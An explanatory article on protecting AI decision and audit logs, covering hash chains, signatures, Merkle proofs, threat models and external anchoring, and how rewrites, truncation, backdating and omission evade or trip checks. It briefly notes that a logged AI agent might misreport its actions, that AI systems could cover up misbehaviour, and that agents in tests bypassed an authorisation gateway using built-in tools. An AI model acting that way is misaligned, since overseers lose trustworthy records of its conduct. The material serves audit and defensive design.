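# Tampering with AI audit logs: which attacks survive hash chains and signatures, and what detects them

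## What a decision log records and what hash chains and signatures prove

A decision log is a stored sequence of records, each giving the input, outcome and time of something an AI system decided or did. The organisation that runs the system, called the operator, normally also keeps the log, and a software component called the recorder writes the records. A verifier, who may be an auditor, a regulator, a customer or an expert working for a court, later checks them.

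An operator may have reason to change a record, so many operators protect their logs with two cryptographic tools, hash chains and digital signatures. These tools expose an edit to a single record in the middle of a log. But a log can still pass every check if the operator replaces the whole log with a new one, signs false records with the genuine key, colludes with the verifier, or never records a decision at all. These attacks succeed because hash chains and signatures prove less than their reputation suggests.

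### What one record contains

*No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) gives the example of a request to refund 450 dollars, made by an AI agent, a program that acts by calling software tools. A separate service, the policy decision point, checks the request against the organisation's rules and returns "allow", "deny" or "ask a human". In the system Shaw studied, this service also stores a record of the decision before returning it. The record contains the call's input, the result of every rule, the policy version and an identifier that links it to the request. If someone later asks on whose authority the refund was made, the operator produces this record.

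*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) puts more into each record. Five of its eight fields cover the action the model proposed, the rules it was checked against, the human who approved it, the command that ran and its effects. The other three give the sources the agent had read, the software versions involved, and any other agent that had delegated the task. The record omits the model's written reasoning because it varies between models and versions, raises privacy and property concerns, and may fall under a provider's ban on logging. Such a log can therefore establish what an agent proposed and did, but seldom why.

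No single format for decision logs dominates. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes one to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards. The proposed format requires the agent's identity, the type of action, the outcome and a trust level, but leaves signatures optional.

### Hashes and the hash chain

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. According to the *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) from NIST, the US standards agency, an approved hash function should be one-way, meaning that nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given hash. It should also be collision-resistant, meaning that nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same hash. SHA-256, the function used in most of the logs discussed here, always produces a 256-bit hash.

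A hash lets a record commit to data that the record does not contain. In *Mandato* (2026), a design for checking agents' actions against signed mandates, the recorder stores hashes in place of sensitive values, and the operator can disclose the values later for comparison. *aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorisation system for agents, erases the contents of expired records but keeps their hashes, so the log still verifies. A verifier can then confirm that a decision happened and what its outcome was, but can no longer read the input. A bare hash hides little when there are few possible values, since anyone can hash each one and compare.

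A hash chain makes each record's hash depend on the record before it. If eᵢ is the i-th record and H the hash function, then

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ),

where ‖ means joining two strings end to end and h₀ is a fixed starting value. The latest hash is the head of the chain. Because h₅ depends on h₄, which depends on h₃, and so on, the head commits to every record before it. The construction is old: *Bounded Loops* (2026), which uses it to log the runs of AI agents, credits it to Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey's work of 1998.

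### Five records worked by hand

A toy hash makes the checks visible. Take the previous hash, multiply it by 7, add the amount of the refund and keep the last three digits. With a starting value of 1, five refunds give this chain:

| Record | Refund (dollars) | Stored previous hash | Stored own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 1 | 127 |
| 2 | 80 | 127 | 969 |
| 3 | 450 | 969 | 233 |
| 4 | 60 | 233 | 691 |
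| 5 | 200 | 691 | 37 |

The verifier makes two checks on each record, the same two that *AuditWeave* (2026) describes for its evidence log. It recomputes the hash from the record's contents and compares it with the stored hash, then checks that the stored previous hash matches the hash of the record before. *aiAuthZ* also looks for gaps in the sequence numbers and reports which check failed first.

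Suppose someone changes record 3 from 450 dollars to 45. The fresh calculation is 7 × 969 + 45 = 6,828, so the hash should be 828, but the log holds 233, and the first check fails at record 3. A more careful tamperer also replaces 233 with 828. Record 3 then passes, but the second check fails at record 4, which still holds 233 as its previous hash. Correcting that entry makes record 4's own hash wrong, because it should now be 856 rather than 691. Each repair moves the failure to the next record. If the tamperer recomputes everything to the end, no check fails, and the only trace is that the head has changed from 37 to 192.

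The last record is easier to alter because no later record contains its hash. An attacker can change record 5 from 200 dollars to 20, recalculate its hash as 857, and write that over the old hash, 37. Records 1 to 4 are untouched, and both checks pass on all five records. *Bounded Loops* points out that the last record in a log of an agent's run usually holds the final verdict, which is what someone would edit to make a failed run look like a success. Dropping the last record also works because, as *BioFirewall* (2026) notes about its own biosecurity screening log, every opening stretch of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. To detect either attack, the verifier must have learned the head from somewhere other than the log.

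The toy function also shows why a hash function needs collision resistance. If an attacker changes record 3 to 1,450 dollars, the calculation gives 8,233, which again ends in 233. The forged refund passes the check without any other change, and the head stays the same. With SHA-256, finding such a replacement is computationally infeasible.

### Why records need one fixed byte form

Hash functions work on bytes, and the same record can be written as many different byte sequences. JSON, a common text format for structured data, allows a record's fields to appear in any order with any amount of space between them. It also allows the same number to be written in several ways, such as 4.50 and 4.5, or 2e-3 and 0.002. If a recorder saves a record in one form and a verifier's software writes it out in another, the hashes will differ even though nobody changed the data.

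Canonical serialisation prevents this by fixing one byte form for each record before hashing. *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, does this for JSON by removing the spaces between elements, sorting the fields by name, writing each number in one prescribed way, and encoding the result as UTF-8. The scheme holds numbers at a limited precision, so designers should store whole numbers beyond about nine quadrillion, such as long account identifiers, as text. It also leaves text unchanged, so an "é" stored as one character and an "é" stored as an "e" followed by an accent look alike on a screen but produce different hashes. Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid JSON for such reasons and use a deterministic form of CBOR, a compact binary format.

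Changing which fields are hashed can cause the same false alarm on a larger scale. The documentation of waxseal, an open-source library for hash-chained agent logs, describes a case at an unnamed production system. Its developers added fields to the hash without marking which records followed the old rule. The verifier applied the new rule to every record, so all the historical ones failed, and the output looked as if the entire archive had been tampered with.

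waxseal's remedy is to store in each record a fingerprint of the rule that produced its hash, so that old records verify under the old rule. If the verifier's software does not recognise a fingerprint, it reports the record as "unverifiable", with a different exit code from "broken". The distinction spares an operator from a false accusation after a software rollback. An auditor should still not count "unverifiable" as a pass, because a tamperer would much prefer that label to the other one, and should obtain the software version that can check the record.

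### Signatures and authentication codes

Anyone who can write to the log can recompute a plain hash chain, because the calculation needs no secret. Creating a digital signature requires a secret, the signer's private key. The signer uses it to sign particular data, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature fits that data. Without the private key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature on different data.

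The operator does not have to sign every record. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) describes a scheme for recording AI agent sessions in which a server signs the opening entry and, at the close, the final hash, or head. A verifier checks the first signature, recalculates every hash in between and checks the second signature against the result. One signature on the head covers all the records because the head depends on all of them. A checkpoint is a signed statement of the log's head and length at one moment. In the five-record example, a checkpoint stating "five records, head 37" would expose the edit to record 5, as long as the tamperer cannot sign a new checkpoint.

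A message authentication code, or MAC, also depends on a secret, but the same key both creates and checks it. HMAC, a widely used type, computes the code from the key and the message with a hash function. Sönmez Turan and Brandão (2024) stress in *Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)* that the assurance a MAC gives does not carry over to third parties. If an operator gives a regulator the key to check the log, either of them could from then on have produced any code in it, and a court cannot tell which one did. MACs suit an operator's internal checks, but a signature is better when an outsider has to rely on the result.

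### Merkle trees and their two proofs

A hash chain is awkward when a verifier is allowed to see only part of a log. To check record 3 of the example against the head, a customer would also need records 4 and 5, which may concern other people. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) defines the version that public logs of website certificates use. The log hashes each record into a leaf, joins neighbouring leaves and hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains. Before hashing, it adds one prefix byte to the input for a leaf and a different one to the input for an inner node, so that nobody can pass one off as the other.

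For the five refunds, call the leaves L1 to L5. L1 and L2 combine into N12, L3 and L4 into N34, and those two into N1234. Combining N1234 with L5 gives the root. An inclusion proof shows that a record is in the tree. For record 3, it consists of L4, N12 and L5. The customer hashes record 3 to get L3, combines it with L4 to get N34, combines N12 with N34 to get N1234, then combines that with L5 and compares the result with the root. The customer doesn't receive the contents of any other record. Even with a million records, the proof needs at most 20 hashes.

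A consistency proof shows that a longer log extends a shorter one without altering it. Suppose a verifier kept the root from when the log had three records. The proof from three records to five consists of the hashes L3, L4, N12 and L5. The verifier rebuilds the old root from N12 and L3, and the new root from all four hashes. If someone had changed record 2 in the meantime, no single value of N12 could produce both roots. A first-time verifier has no old root, so they cannot make this check.

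Many designs use both hash chains and Merkle trees. Bindschaedler and colleagues chain the records to fix their order and build a Merkle tree over each batch to get short proofs. Shaw's system does much the same, with signed checkpoints over ranges of a chain.

### What a valid log proves

A valid chain proves that the records are consistent with a given head. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (2025) proves that anyone who could produce two different sequences of records with the same head could also find a collision in the hash function. The proof works backwards from the head. If the two heads are equal, the inputs to the last step were either equal or a collision. If they were equal, the same reasoning applies to the step before. Since the sequences differ somewhere, repeating this must eventually reveal a collision. The proof takes the head as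 given, so if the operator supplies both the records and the head, the verifier learns only that they match each other.

A valid signature proves that a holder of the private key signed these bytes, but it doesn't identify the holder. NIST distinguishes verifying a signature, which is a mathematical check, from validating it, which also requires assurance about the key's owner. Without that assurance, in the standard's example, anyone could make a key pair, sign a message and claim that the President of the United States had signed it. A certificate from a trusted authority ties a key to a name, but it cannot show whether the named organisation, one of its employees or a thief used the key on a given day.

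A signature also doesn't prove when a record was signed. An operator can sign a record today and date it last March. Barker (2009) explained in guidance for NIST that a date inside a signed message is not evidence of the signing time unless there is independent reason to trust the date. NIST (2025) withdrew that guidance because newer time-stamping standards cover the subject more fully, but the point still holds.

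The checks also don't rule out a second version of the log, because the same key can sign two different histories and each will verify by itself. Laurie and colleagues warn that a dishonest log operator could defeat their proofs by showing different clients different views of the log.

Finally, hash chains and signatures cannot reveal a decision that the recorder never received. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) explains that leaving out an action changes neither the signed records nor the checkpoint over them, so both still verify. If an agent makes six refunds and the recorder logs only five, the chain of five is valid. The claim in *Mandato* that an auditor can check "completeness and integrity" without trusting the operator therefore needs a narrow reading, in which the auditor can establish that no record is missing from the set that the checkpoints cover.

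## Who could tamper with the log and what each of them controls

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* argues that trust in a record depends on who wrote it and who could change it, and this applies even to a valid log. A threat model is a written statement of who might attack a system, what each attacker can reach, and what the designer assumes they cannot do. A decision log needs one because a defence that stops a thief with a stolen database password may do nothing against the company that owns the database.

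### Drawing up the threat model

What a log shows depends on five things: the stored records, the signing key, the clock that supplies the times, the recorder's code, and the verifier's software and settings. For each of these, the designer can list every person, program and company able to change or use it, including those with indirect access, such as the right to restore backups or deploy new code. In a small firm, the same engineer may appear on all five lists. A designer who considers each kind of access separately will miss the worst attack, in which that engineer combines them.

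Designers easily forget that an attacker may control the verifier's settings. If the verifier takes the public key from the same folder as the log, an attacker without access to the genuine signing key can sign a rewritten log with a new key pair and leave the new public key in the folder. Every signature will then verify. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes a prototype that returns a signed receipt for each policy decision. It prevents this attack because its verifier never trusts a key merely because it came with the signature, so the auditor has to obtain the key independently. The prototype does not authenticate the times that calling programs supply, so whoever controls a calling program can choose the times it supplies.

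The designer must also decide when to assume the attacker takes control. In *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, Schneier and Kelsey assume that the logging machine works as intended until an attacker captures it. They point out that the attacker can then make it write anything, so no security measure can protect the new entries. Their method protects only the entries made before the capture. Bindschaedler and colleagues set the same limit for logs of AI agents.

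Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* makes a harsher assumption, that the logger is untrusted from the first day, even though it alone builds and signs the log. Schneier and Kelsey's method can still protect records written before an intruder breaks in, but if the operator meant to deceive from the start, there is no earlier period of honest logging to protect. A log meant to settle disputes with its own operator therefore needs the harsher assumption.

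Crosby and Wallach still trust programs to behave correctly when they submit events, though not afterwards, and assume that at least one auditor is incorruptible. They also note that tampering goes undetected if nobody examines the log.

### Possible attackers and their motives

An outsider with write access to storage can change the records but cannot sign new ones or alter the recorder. Ma and Tsudik write in *A New Approach to Secure Logging* that an experienced intruder often attacks the logging system first, to remove traces of the break-in or to frame an innocent user. They define an outsider as someone who knew none of the logging machine's secrets before breaking in. This includes an employee without any keys, which is useful because the cryptography's protection depends on what the attacker knows, not on who employs them.

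A database administrator can change the records and the database's own timestamps, and often the database software. *Tamper Detection in Audit Logs* (Snodgrass, Yao and Collberg, 2004) considers an attacker with this much control, who could re-run every past transaction with any changes they liked and replace the original database with the result, which would be consistent throughout. The motive may be personal, as when the administrator of a refund system wants to hide a refund to a friend. The attacker in *Accountability of Things* (2023), a logging scheme for smart devices, may be an authorised insider who wants to hide an incriminating access.

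The operator, as an organisation, can reach everything its employees can: the records, key, clock and recorder code. It often supplies the verification software as well. It may tamper to avoid a fine, win a lawsuit or keep a customer. Dividing the logging work between departments doesn't prevent this. In a worked case in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, the agent, the firm's authorisation server and the firm's mail gateway each record every email the agent sends. If an employee falsifies the agent's log, the other two records will contradict it. But the firm controls all three, so its management could change them together.

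The next attacker is anyone who can use the signing key. More people and programs can usually use the key than copy it, because any employee or program that can submit data to a signing service can get a valid signature without seeing the key. In the reference release of *BioFirewall*, the development key is in the same process as the screening software, so anyone who controls that process can authenticate a false document. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) compares existing tools that sign records of agents' actions, and in most of them the signer is on the operator's side. One of them, Pipelock, signs in a separate process beside the agent, which keeps the key away from the agent, but the operator still runs that process.

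The storage provider holds the log data, so it can delete records, withhold them or return an older copy. It normally has no signing key and no stake in any particular decision, but it might want to conceal data loss, or a customer might persuade it to help tamper with the log. If the recorder also runs on the provider's machines, the designer should assume that the provider can reach the recorder's code and perhaps the signing key.

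A dishonest verifier controls the checking software and the report, so it can approve a log that failed the check without altering the log itself. Snodgrass and colleagues cite Enron and WorldCom, where supposedly independent auditors conspired with the companies they audited to hide expenses and invent revenue. A verifier may also hold a secret key. Ma and Tsudik count a malicious verifier as an insider because their scheme uses message authentication codes, which can't be checked without one.

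The AI system being logged is also a possible attacker if its permissions extend to the log. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, keep the log in a separate store that the agent cannot modify. They have the software around the model write the records, because the model might misreport what it read or why it acted. Rein (2026) argues in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that developers should treat the systems that record and display AI output as security-critical infrastructure. The evaluator METR published the piece after incidents in which AI systems pursued goals their supervisors would not have approved of.

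### Which access each attack needs

The table below lists eight attacks and the access each requires. In a plain chain, the records have hashes but no signatures. In a signed chain, the operator also signs checkpoints, and the latest checkpoint covers every record. The answers apply to a verifier who has no earlier copy of the log or its head, holds the genuine public key, and runs honest software.

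| Attack | What the attacker does | Access needed | Does a plain chain catch it? | Does a signed chain catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | Changes one record and at most its own hash | Stored records | Yes, except in the last record | Yes |
| Reorder | Swaps records without recomputing the chain | Stored records | Yes | Yes |
| Truncation | Deletes the newest records | Stored records | No | Only if no older checkpoint fits the shortened log |
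| Full rewrite | Replaces the log from some record onward and recomputes the rest | Stored records, plus the signing key if the chain is signed | No | Yes if the attacker lacks the key, otherwise no |
| Backdating | Gives a record a false, earlier time | Clock or recorder code | No | No |
| Split view | Shows different versions to different verifiers | Control of what each verifier receives, plus the signing key if the chain is signed | No | No |
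| Omission | Keeps a decision out of the log | Recorder code, or the path from the AI system to the recorder | No | No |
| False record | Records something that did not happen | The recorder's input or code | No | No |

Anyone who can write to storage can also append an invented record to an unsigned hash chain, or insert a backdated one and recompute the hashes from that point on. If the chain is signed, they would need the signing key as well.

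In the previous section's refund log, changing record 3 and recomputing the chain moved the head from 37 to 192, and no check failed. If a database administrator tries this after the operator has signed a checkpoint for five records with head 37, the forgery fails because the administrator has no signature for 192. But if the administrator's account can also submit data to the signing service, the service will sign the new head and the forgery will pass. An auditor should therefore ask to see which accounts have that permission.

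The administrator could instead delete record 5, leaving four records with a head of 691. If the operator signs a checkpoint after every record, a genuine checkpoint already exists for "four records, head 691", and the administrator only has to remove the newer checkpoint. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) describes the same weakness in systems that store readable authentication tags next to the log entries. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a safety design for robots controlled by language models, similarly notes that its own hash chain would not by itself stop an attacker from deleting the entire log or substituting a new chain.

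Published test results can give a more favourable impression, because researchers choose which rows of the table to test. *AuditWeave* reports that verification caught all 2,000 of its randomised trials, 500 each of editing a record, swapping two records, deleting one and inserting a forged one. This confirms that the software works as a hash chain should, which is all that *AuditWeave* claims. In every trial, though, the simulated attacker left the rest of the chain unchanged. An attacker with the same write access who also recomputed the later hashes would have passed verification.

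Bindschaedler and colleagues include forks among their tests and report that their full system caught every attack. They say this result depends on at least one of three conditions: the checkpoints anchored outside the operator's control remain available and unchanged, the verifier's keys and any outside observers remain uncompromised, or someone copied the raw log to another machine before the break-in. They make no guarantees against an attacker who defeats all three.

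### What recent designs exclude

Designers of logs for AI systems often name the attackers they exclude, most often a party with full control of the operator's machines. Beshane does not claim to stop "a root adversary", an attacker with unrestricted control of the computer, who replaces the program, the keys, the log and the verifier's settings all at once. Those are four of the five things in the threat model above, and such an attacker can usually set the fifth, the clock. Shah and Kathrotia exclude "an operator who can rewrite the store" and any compromise of the software that writes the records. *AuditWeave* does not by itself defend against anyone who controls the storage and recomputes the whole chain.

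Two other designs set the same limit by listing what they trust. *BioFirewall* trusts its rules, its key store and the component that writes its log. Its attacker is a user who submits a misleading genome-editing plan and controls the plan's free text and the order and timing of requests. In the current release, one administrator controls both the log and the verifier, so the chain detects accidents and "unprivileged tampering but not a privileged rewrite". With an optional key in the hash calculation, it would also detect tampering by someone who can write to the log but lacks the key. *aiAuthZ* defends against anyone who can place text in front of an AI agent, replay old messages or try to forge a user's identity. It runs on a separate gateway machine, and concedes that "a fully compromised gateway host defeats the design". Someone with the privileges to rewrite its whole audit database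 could do so undetected unless an outside party held the head.

Designs also exclude stolen and misused keys from the attacks they cover. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) proposes a way to apportion responsibility when several AI agents, robots and people cause an accident together. Every participant signs its own messages. The attacker may control any number of participants and the network between them, but the paper assumes that signing keys are never stolen. It does not count an insider's use of a valid key to sign malicious instructions as an attack on the record. The messages verify and point to the insider, as intended, and a later analysis of who breached which duty should expose the misconduct.

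This reasoning works when each participant has its own key and the question is who gave an instruction. It does not apply to a log that the operator signs with a single key. If the operator signs a record of a human approval that never happened, the signature correctly identifies the operator as the source, but nothing in the log shows that the approval is false.

A third group of exclusions concerns events that never reached the protected part of the log. In *Audita*, the recorder collects messages over a fixed period called an epoch, then seals them by signing their Merkle root. The guarantee about deleted messages covers sealed epochs, so it does not cover a message that disappears before the seal. Du and Chen also assume that participants influence one another only through the recorded channel. Beshane acknowledges that a signer can suppress records it has not yet sealed, although a client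 who kept a signed receipt could demand the matching record. *AuditWeave* assumes honest recording. Bindschaedler and colleagues call completeness an "explicit non-goal". They protect the events that the recorder received but do not promise that it received them all.

Most of these exclusions correspond to attacks that neither kind of chain catches, or that a signed chain stops only while the key is safe. The designs mainly protect an honest operator against intruders without privileges, manipulated agents, dishonest participants and accidental damage. This is partly because of where the software runs. If the operator owns the machine that holds the recorder, the key and the log, no calculation on that machine can constrain the operator. These are a handful of research designs, several of them prototypes, so they are not evidence of how often commercial logs have the same limits. Logs from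 a vendor that publishes no threat model may well have the same gaps.

Two designs avoid trusting the operator by trusting outside parties instead. Figuera's *Notarized Agents* allows the attacker to control the agent, the operator's machines, the network path and all of the operator's own monitoring. It has the outside services that the agent calls sign receipts for what they received. The design assumes that these services' keys are safe and that at least one service is honest, and it cannot detect what the services fabricate if all of them collude with the operator. In 2004, Snodgrass and colleagues allowed the attacker to take over the entire database server, but relied on an outside notary and a separate validator that the attacker could not reach.

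A declared exclusion is therefore a limit on a design's scope, not a defect. *AuditWeave* introduces its threat model by saying that the value of an integrity claim "rests entirely on its scope". The exclusion becomes a problem when someone uses the log to answer a question outside that scope. A payments team that wants to know whether a crash destroyed any refund records can use Beshane's prototype as it stands, because nobody suspects the operator. A customer who accuses the operator of altering a refund record cannot rely on the same log alone, because the design excludes attacks by the operator. Anyone judging a log for a particular case can list who would gain from a false record and check whether the design excludes any of them.

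Some exclusions also require the installer to do extra work. *aiAuthZ* protects only the actions that pass through its gateway. In tests with two agent systems that kept their own built-in tools, the model used those tools to perform the sensitive action without going through the gateway, so the installer has to disable the built-in tools. *BioFirewall* writes a marker into every document signed with its development key, but the verifier rejects such documents only if the installer configures it to. An auditor who finds either exclusion in a system's documentation should ask the operator for evidence that the work was done.

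## Detecting a log that has been rewritten or cut short

Most of the designs just described do not cover an attacker who can replace the whole log, because nothing inside the log can reveal the replacement. To detect it, a verifier needs an anchor, which is an older copy of the head or checkpoint held where the attacker could not change it. An anchor's value depends on who holds it, how often the operator makes a new one, and whether anyone compares it with the log.

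### How a full rewrite passes every check

Suppose an employee of the refund firm changes record 3 from 450 dollars to 45, as in the earlier example, and uses the recorder's hashing code to recompute the hashes through the end of the log. The new head is 192. If the firm signs its checkpoints, the employee also submits this head to the signing service. Finally, the employee replaces the old file with the new one.

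Every check passes because each one compares one part of the file with another part or with the firm's own key. The old head, 37, would expose the forgery, but the file no longer contains it.

Hashing and signing a long log takes little computing power. Ten million records of 500 bytes each total 5 gigabytes, which a computer that hashes 500 megabytes a second can process in ten seconds. A real recorder is slower because it also has to convert each record into a fixed byte form. Bindschaedler and colleagues' Python prototype took a median of 48.2 microseconds to serialise and chain one event, so ten million would take about eight minutes. Signing adds little to this. At one record a second, ten million records cover about 116 days, and hourly checkpoints would need fewer than 2,800 signatures.

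*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) proposed linked timestamps and already addressed this attack. A client sends the hash of a document to a service that dates documents for many clients. The service returns a signed certificate containing a sequence number, the time, the client's identity, the hash, the details of the previous request, and a hash that links back to all the earlier ones. When the next request arrives, the service tells the previous client who made it. Someone who doubts certificate 3 can ask client 4 for certificate 4, which must contain the hash of document 3, then go on to client 5 or back to client 2. The service cannot insert a document into last week's sequence because its clients already hold last week's certificates.

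Haber and Stornetta concluded that the only remaining way to cheat was to prepare a fake chain longer than even the most suspicious challenger would check. Just (1998) replied in *Some Timestamping Protocol Failures* that a single user who colludes with the service could still backdate a timestamp. Haber and Stornetta's scheme relies on the clients, who hold the links and have no common reason to lie. In an ordinary decision log, the operator holds every link and can compute a fake chain in ten seconds.

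### Why a shortened log also verifies

Cutting records off the end of a log requires no rehashing, because the remaining records still form a valid chain. If the employee deletes records 4 and 5, the log ends at record 3 with head 233, which was the correct head when record 3 was the newest. Sequence numbers don't reveal the deletion either, because removing the highest numbers leaves no gap. To a verifier, the result looks like a complete log with fewer events.

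The verification function in *BioFirewall* therefore accepts a head and an entry count that someone has kept elsewhere. The verifier needs the count to find the right record once the log has grown. If the verifier holds a count of five and a head of 37, and the log now has eight records, it compares the hash at record 5 with 37. If the log has only four records, the check fails at once.

An outside copy protects only the log records it covers. If the newest copy covers the first three records, deleting records 4 and 5 leaves a log that matches the copy exactly.

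### Anchoring step by step

Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, suggested that a company could link its own accounting records and send the final value for each period to an outside service. Anchoring a decision log follows the same procedure:

1. The recorder closes a batch of records after a fixed time or a fixed number of records, and starts the next one.
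2. It computes a Merkle root over the batch and combines it with the value from the batch before. Bindschaedler and colleagues use Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁), where Mₜ is the root of batch t and Rₜ₋₁ is the previous combined value. The newest value then commits to every earlier batch.
3. The operator sends the combined value and the number of records to an outside party. With SHA-256 the value is 32 bytes long, and no record leaves the operator's systems.
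4. The outside party returns a receipt showing when it had the value, and the operator keeps the receipt with the log.
5. Later, a verifier recomputes the value from the stored records and compares it with the outside copy.

If the firm had anchored "five records, head 37", the rewritten refund log would fail the last step because its records produce the head 192. Several anchors also narrow down where the change happened. If an earlier anchor for two records still matches, the altered record must be one of the last three.

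The proof that two different logs cannot share a head assumes a trusted head, which an anchor supplies. *AuthGuard-R* builds on this to prove that, as long as the hash function resists collisions, nobody can feasibly change, insert, delete or reorder an anchored record without the log failing its comparison with the anchor. Anchors do not provide this protection against events being left out of the log in the first place.

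An anchor also limits when the records could have been written. The receipt shows that a batch existed by a certain time, so nobody can add a record to it afterwards. Bayer and colleagues explain that showing something was written after a certain time requires it to include information that nobody could have predicted earlier. An operator can do this by writing each receipt into the log as the first record of the next batch. Every later hash then depends on that receipt. If a record sits between the receipts for 13:00 and 14:00 but is marked 09:00, the verifier knows that the recorder wrote it at least four hours late. Haber and Stornetta point out that if time can pass between an event and its timestamp, no method can establish when the event itself happened.

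### Choosing who holds the anchor

The holder has to be independent of the operator. An append-only log that the operator runs may still show some tampering, but *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), a design for anchoring AI agents' records, points out that a verifier must still trust the operator. A second server under the same administrator has the same problem. Microsoft's database ledger, which hashes and chains transactions, lets customers send the latest hash either to write-protected cloud storage or to a separate service, Azure Confidential Ledger. Microsoft recommends the separate service to customers worried about privileged administrators.

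Four kinds of anchor place the copy outside the operator's organisation. The table's cost and survival columns come largely from the comparison by Bindschaedler and colleagues.

| Anchor | Whom the verifier must trust | Cost | What survives if the operator closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head sent to a counterparty | The counterparty, to keep the head and not help the operator | Negligible | The head, if the counterparty kept it |
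| Timestamping authority | The authority, to keep an accurate clock and a safe key | Low | The receipts, if anyone else has copies |
| Transparency log | The log's operator, to delete nothing and show everyone the same log | Low | The entry, if the log or a copy of it survives |
| Public blockchain | The network, to keep running and not reverse old blocks | From nothing to several dollars an anchor | The anchored value |

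Sending the head to a counterparty takes no special infrastructure. The refund firm could email its checkpoint every hour to its payment processor, and Microsoft lists auditors and business partners among those who can use its database hashes. The operator should sign what it sends, because otherwise a hostile counterparty could make up a head and accuse the operator of tampering. The counterparty should sign a receipt so that it cannot deny having had the checkpoint. The main risk is that the counterparty loses the head or has a reason to protect the operator, so it makes sense to choose one who would lose money if the log were false. Bayer and colleagues went further and proposed printing a daily hash in newspaper advertisements, which libraries would preserve on microfilm, so that anyone tampering with the record would have to alter copies in many places.

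A timestamping authority is a service that signs a hash together with the current time. The usual protocol, RFC 3161, is defined in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001). The authority receives only a hash, checks its length and type, and returns a signed token, which must not name the requester. The token therefore proves that some data existed at a certain time, but not whose data it was or whether the requester also obtained a token for a different version. Todd, who announced the timestamping service OpenTimestamps, describes someone timestamping two conflicting chat logs and later choosing which one to produce. An operator could do the same with two refund logs, and witnesses would be needed to expose the split view.

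The operator usually keeps the tokens, so it could discard any that contradict a rewritten log, but it could not replace them because new tokens would carry the current date. A verifier should therefore calculate how many tokens the schedule requires (720 for a 30-day month of hourly anchors) and ask about any that are missing.

Tokens also depend on the authority's key. Adams and colleagues say that if someone steals the key, nobody can trust any token signed with it unless the authority has a record of the tokens it issued. They suggest getting tokens from two authorities. The key also has a limited life, so an operator that must keep logs for many years has to renew the tokens. Bayer and colleagues corrected a mistake in the 1991 paper about renewal. The new timestamp must cover both the document and the old certificate. If it covers only the old certificate, an attacker who has learned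 to find collisions in the old hash function could substitute a different document that matches that certificate.

A transparency log is an append-only Merkle tree that a third party runs and anyone can inspect. An operator can submit each checkpoint to a transparency log that accepts checkpoints. The certificate logs that Laurie and colleagues describe take only certificates that lead back to an approved authority. Those logs return a signed timestamp for each submission. If a log later cannot prove that it contains the entry, the timestamp is evidence against the log.

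An operator can also organise the decision log itself as a Merkle tree. A verifier who kept an earlier root can then use a consistency proof to check that the operator has only added records since. A shortened log fails the check if it has fewer records than the earlier root covers. For n records, the proof contains at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 hashes. For ten million records, that is at most 25 hashes, or 800 bytes, so a customer could run the check hourly on a phone.

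A public blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers hold and extend one block at a time. OpenTimestamps anchors hashes in the Bitcoin blockchain through servers that are free and need no registration, according to its *A timestamping proof standard*. Todd explains that this is possible because the servers gather any number of hashes into one Merkle tree and put only the root into a Bitcoin transaction. The user's proof is the path from their own hash to the block. Todd expects Bitcoin's block times to be accurate to within two or three hours, and almost certainly to within a day.

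Sources disagree about how far users have to trust such a gathering service. *snaproot* (2026), which proposes a blockchain tool for checking files, argues that users of a similar service, OriginStamp, depend on its continued operation and honesty. Todd argues that an OpenTimestamps aggregation server can do no worse than go offline, because it cannot forge a Bitcoin block. The disagreement is mostly about timing. OpenTimestamps returns an incomplete proof within about a second, and the user relies on a server to complete it until the Bitcoin transaction confirms. The user can then download the complete proof, after which they no longer need the server. An auditor should check that the log's operator has downloaded it.

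Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend choosing an anchor to suit the kind of dispute expected. For internal audits, they consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient. If two firms have already agreed on an auditor, a timestamping authority or transparency log may be cheaper and simpler. A public blockchain makes sense when the parties never agreed on a neutral intermediary. They still need some agreement in advance, because a verifier has to know which blockchain account belongs to the operator. An operator that had not published its account could anchor two different logs from two accounts, then name whichever account suited it in a dispute.

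### How many records stay open to rewriting

Records written since the last anchor have no outside protection. If a system writes r records a second and the operator anchors the log every T seconds, up to r × T records are open to rewriting. At one record a second, hourly anchors leave up to 3,600 records exposed. An intruder who breaks in at a random moment finds 1,800 exposed records on average, but a dishonest operator can rewrite all 3,600 by waiting until just before the next anchor.

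Existing systems use very different intervals. Microsoft's automatic setting produces a hash every 30 seconds, while CloudTrail, which logs activity in Amazon's cloud, produces a digest file every hour, according to AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure*. Each file contains the hashes of the last hour's logs and the signature of the previous file. CloudTrail delivers these files to the customer's storage, so a dishonest customer could delete one but could not forge Amazon's signature on a replacement.

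| Interval | Records exposed at one a second | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 30 | Microsoft's database ledger |
| 100 seconds | 100 | Agent Flight Recorder with batches of 100 |
| 1 hour | 3,600 | AWS CloudTrail |
| 1 day | 86,400 | A daily newspaper notice |

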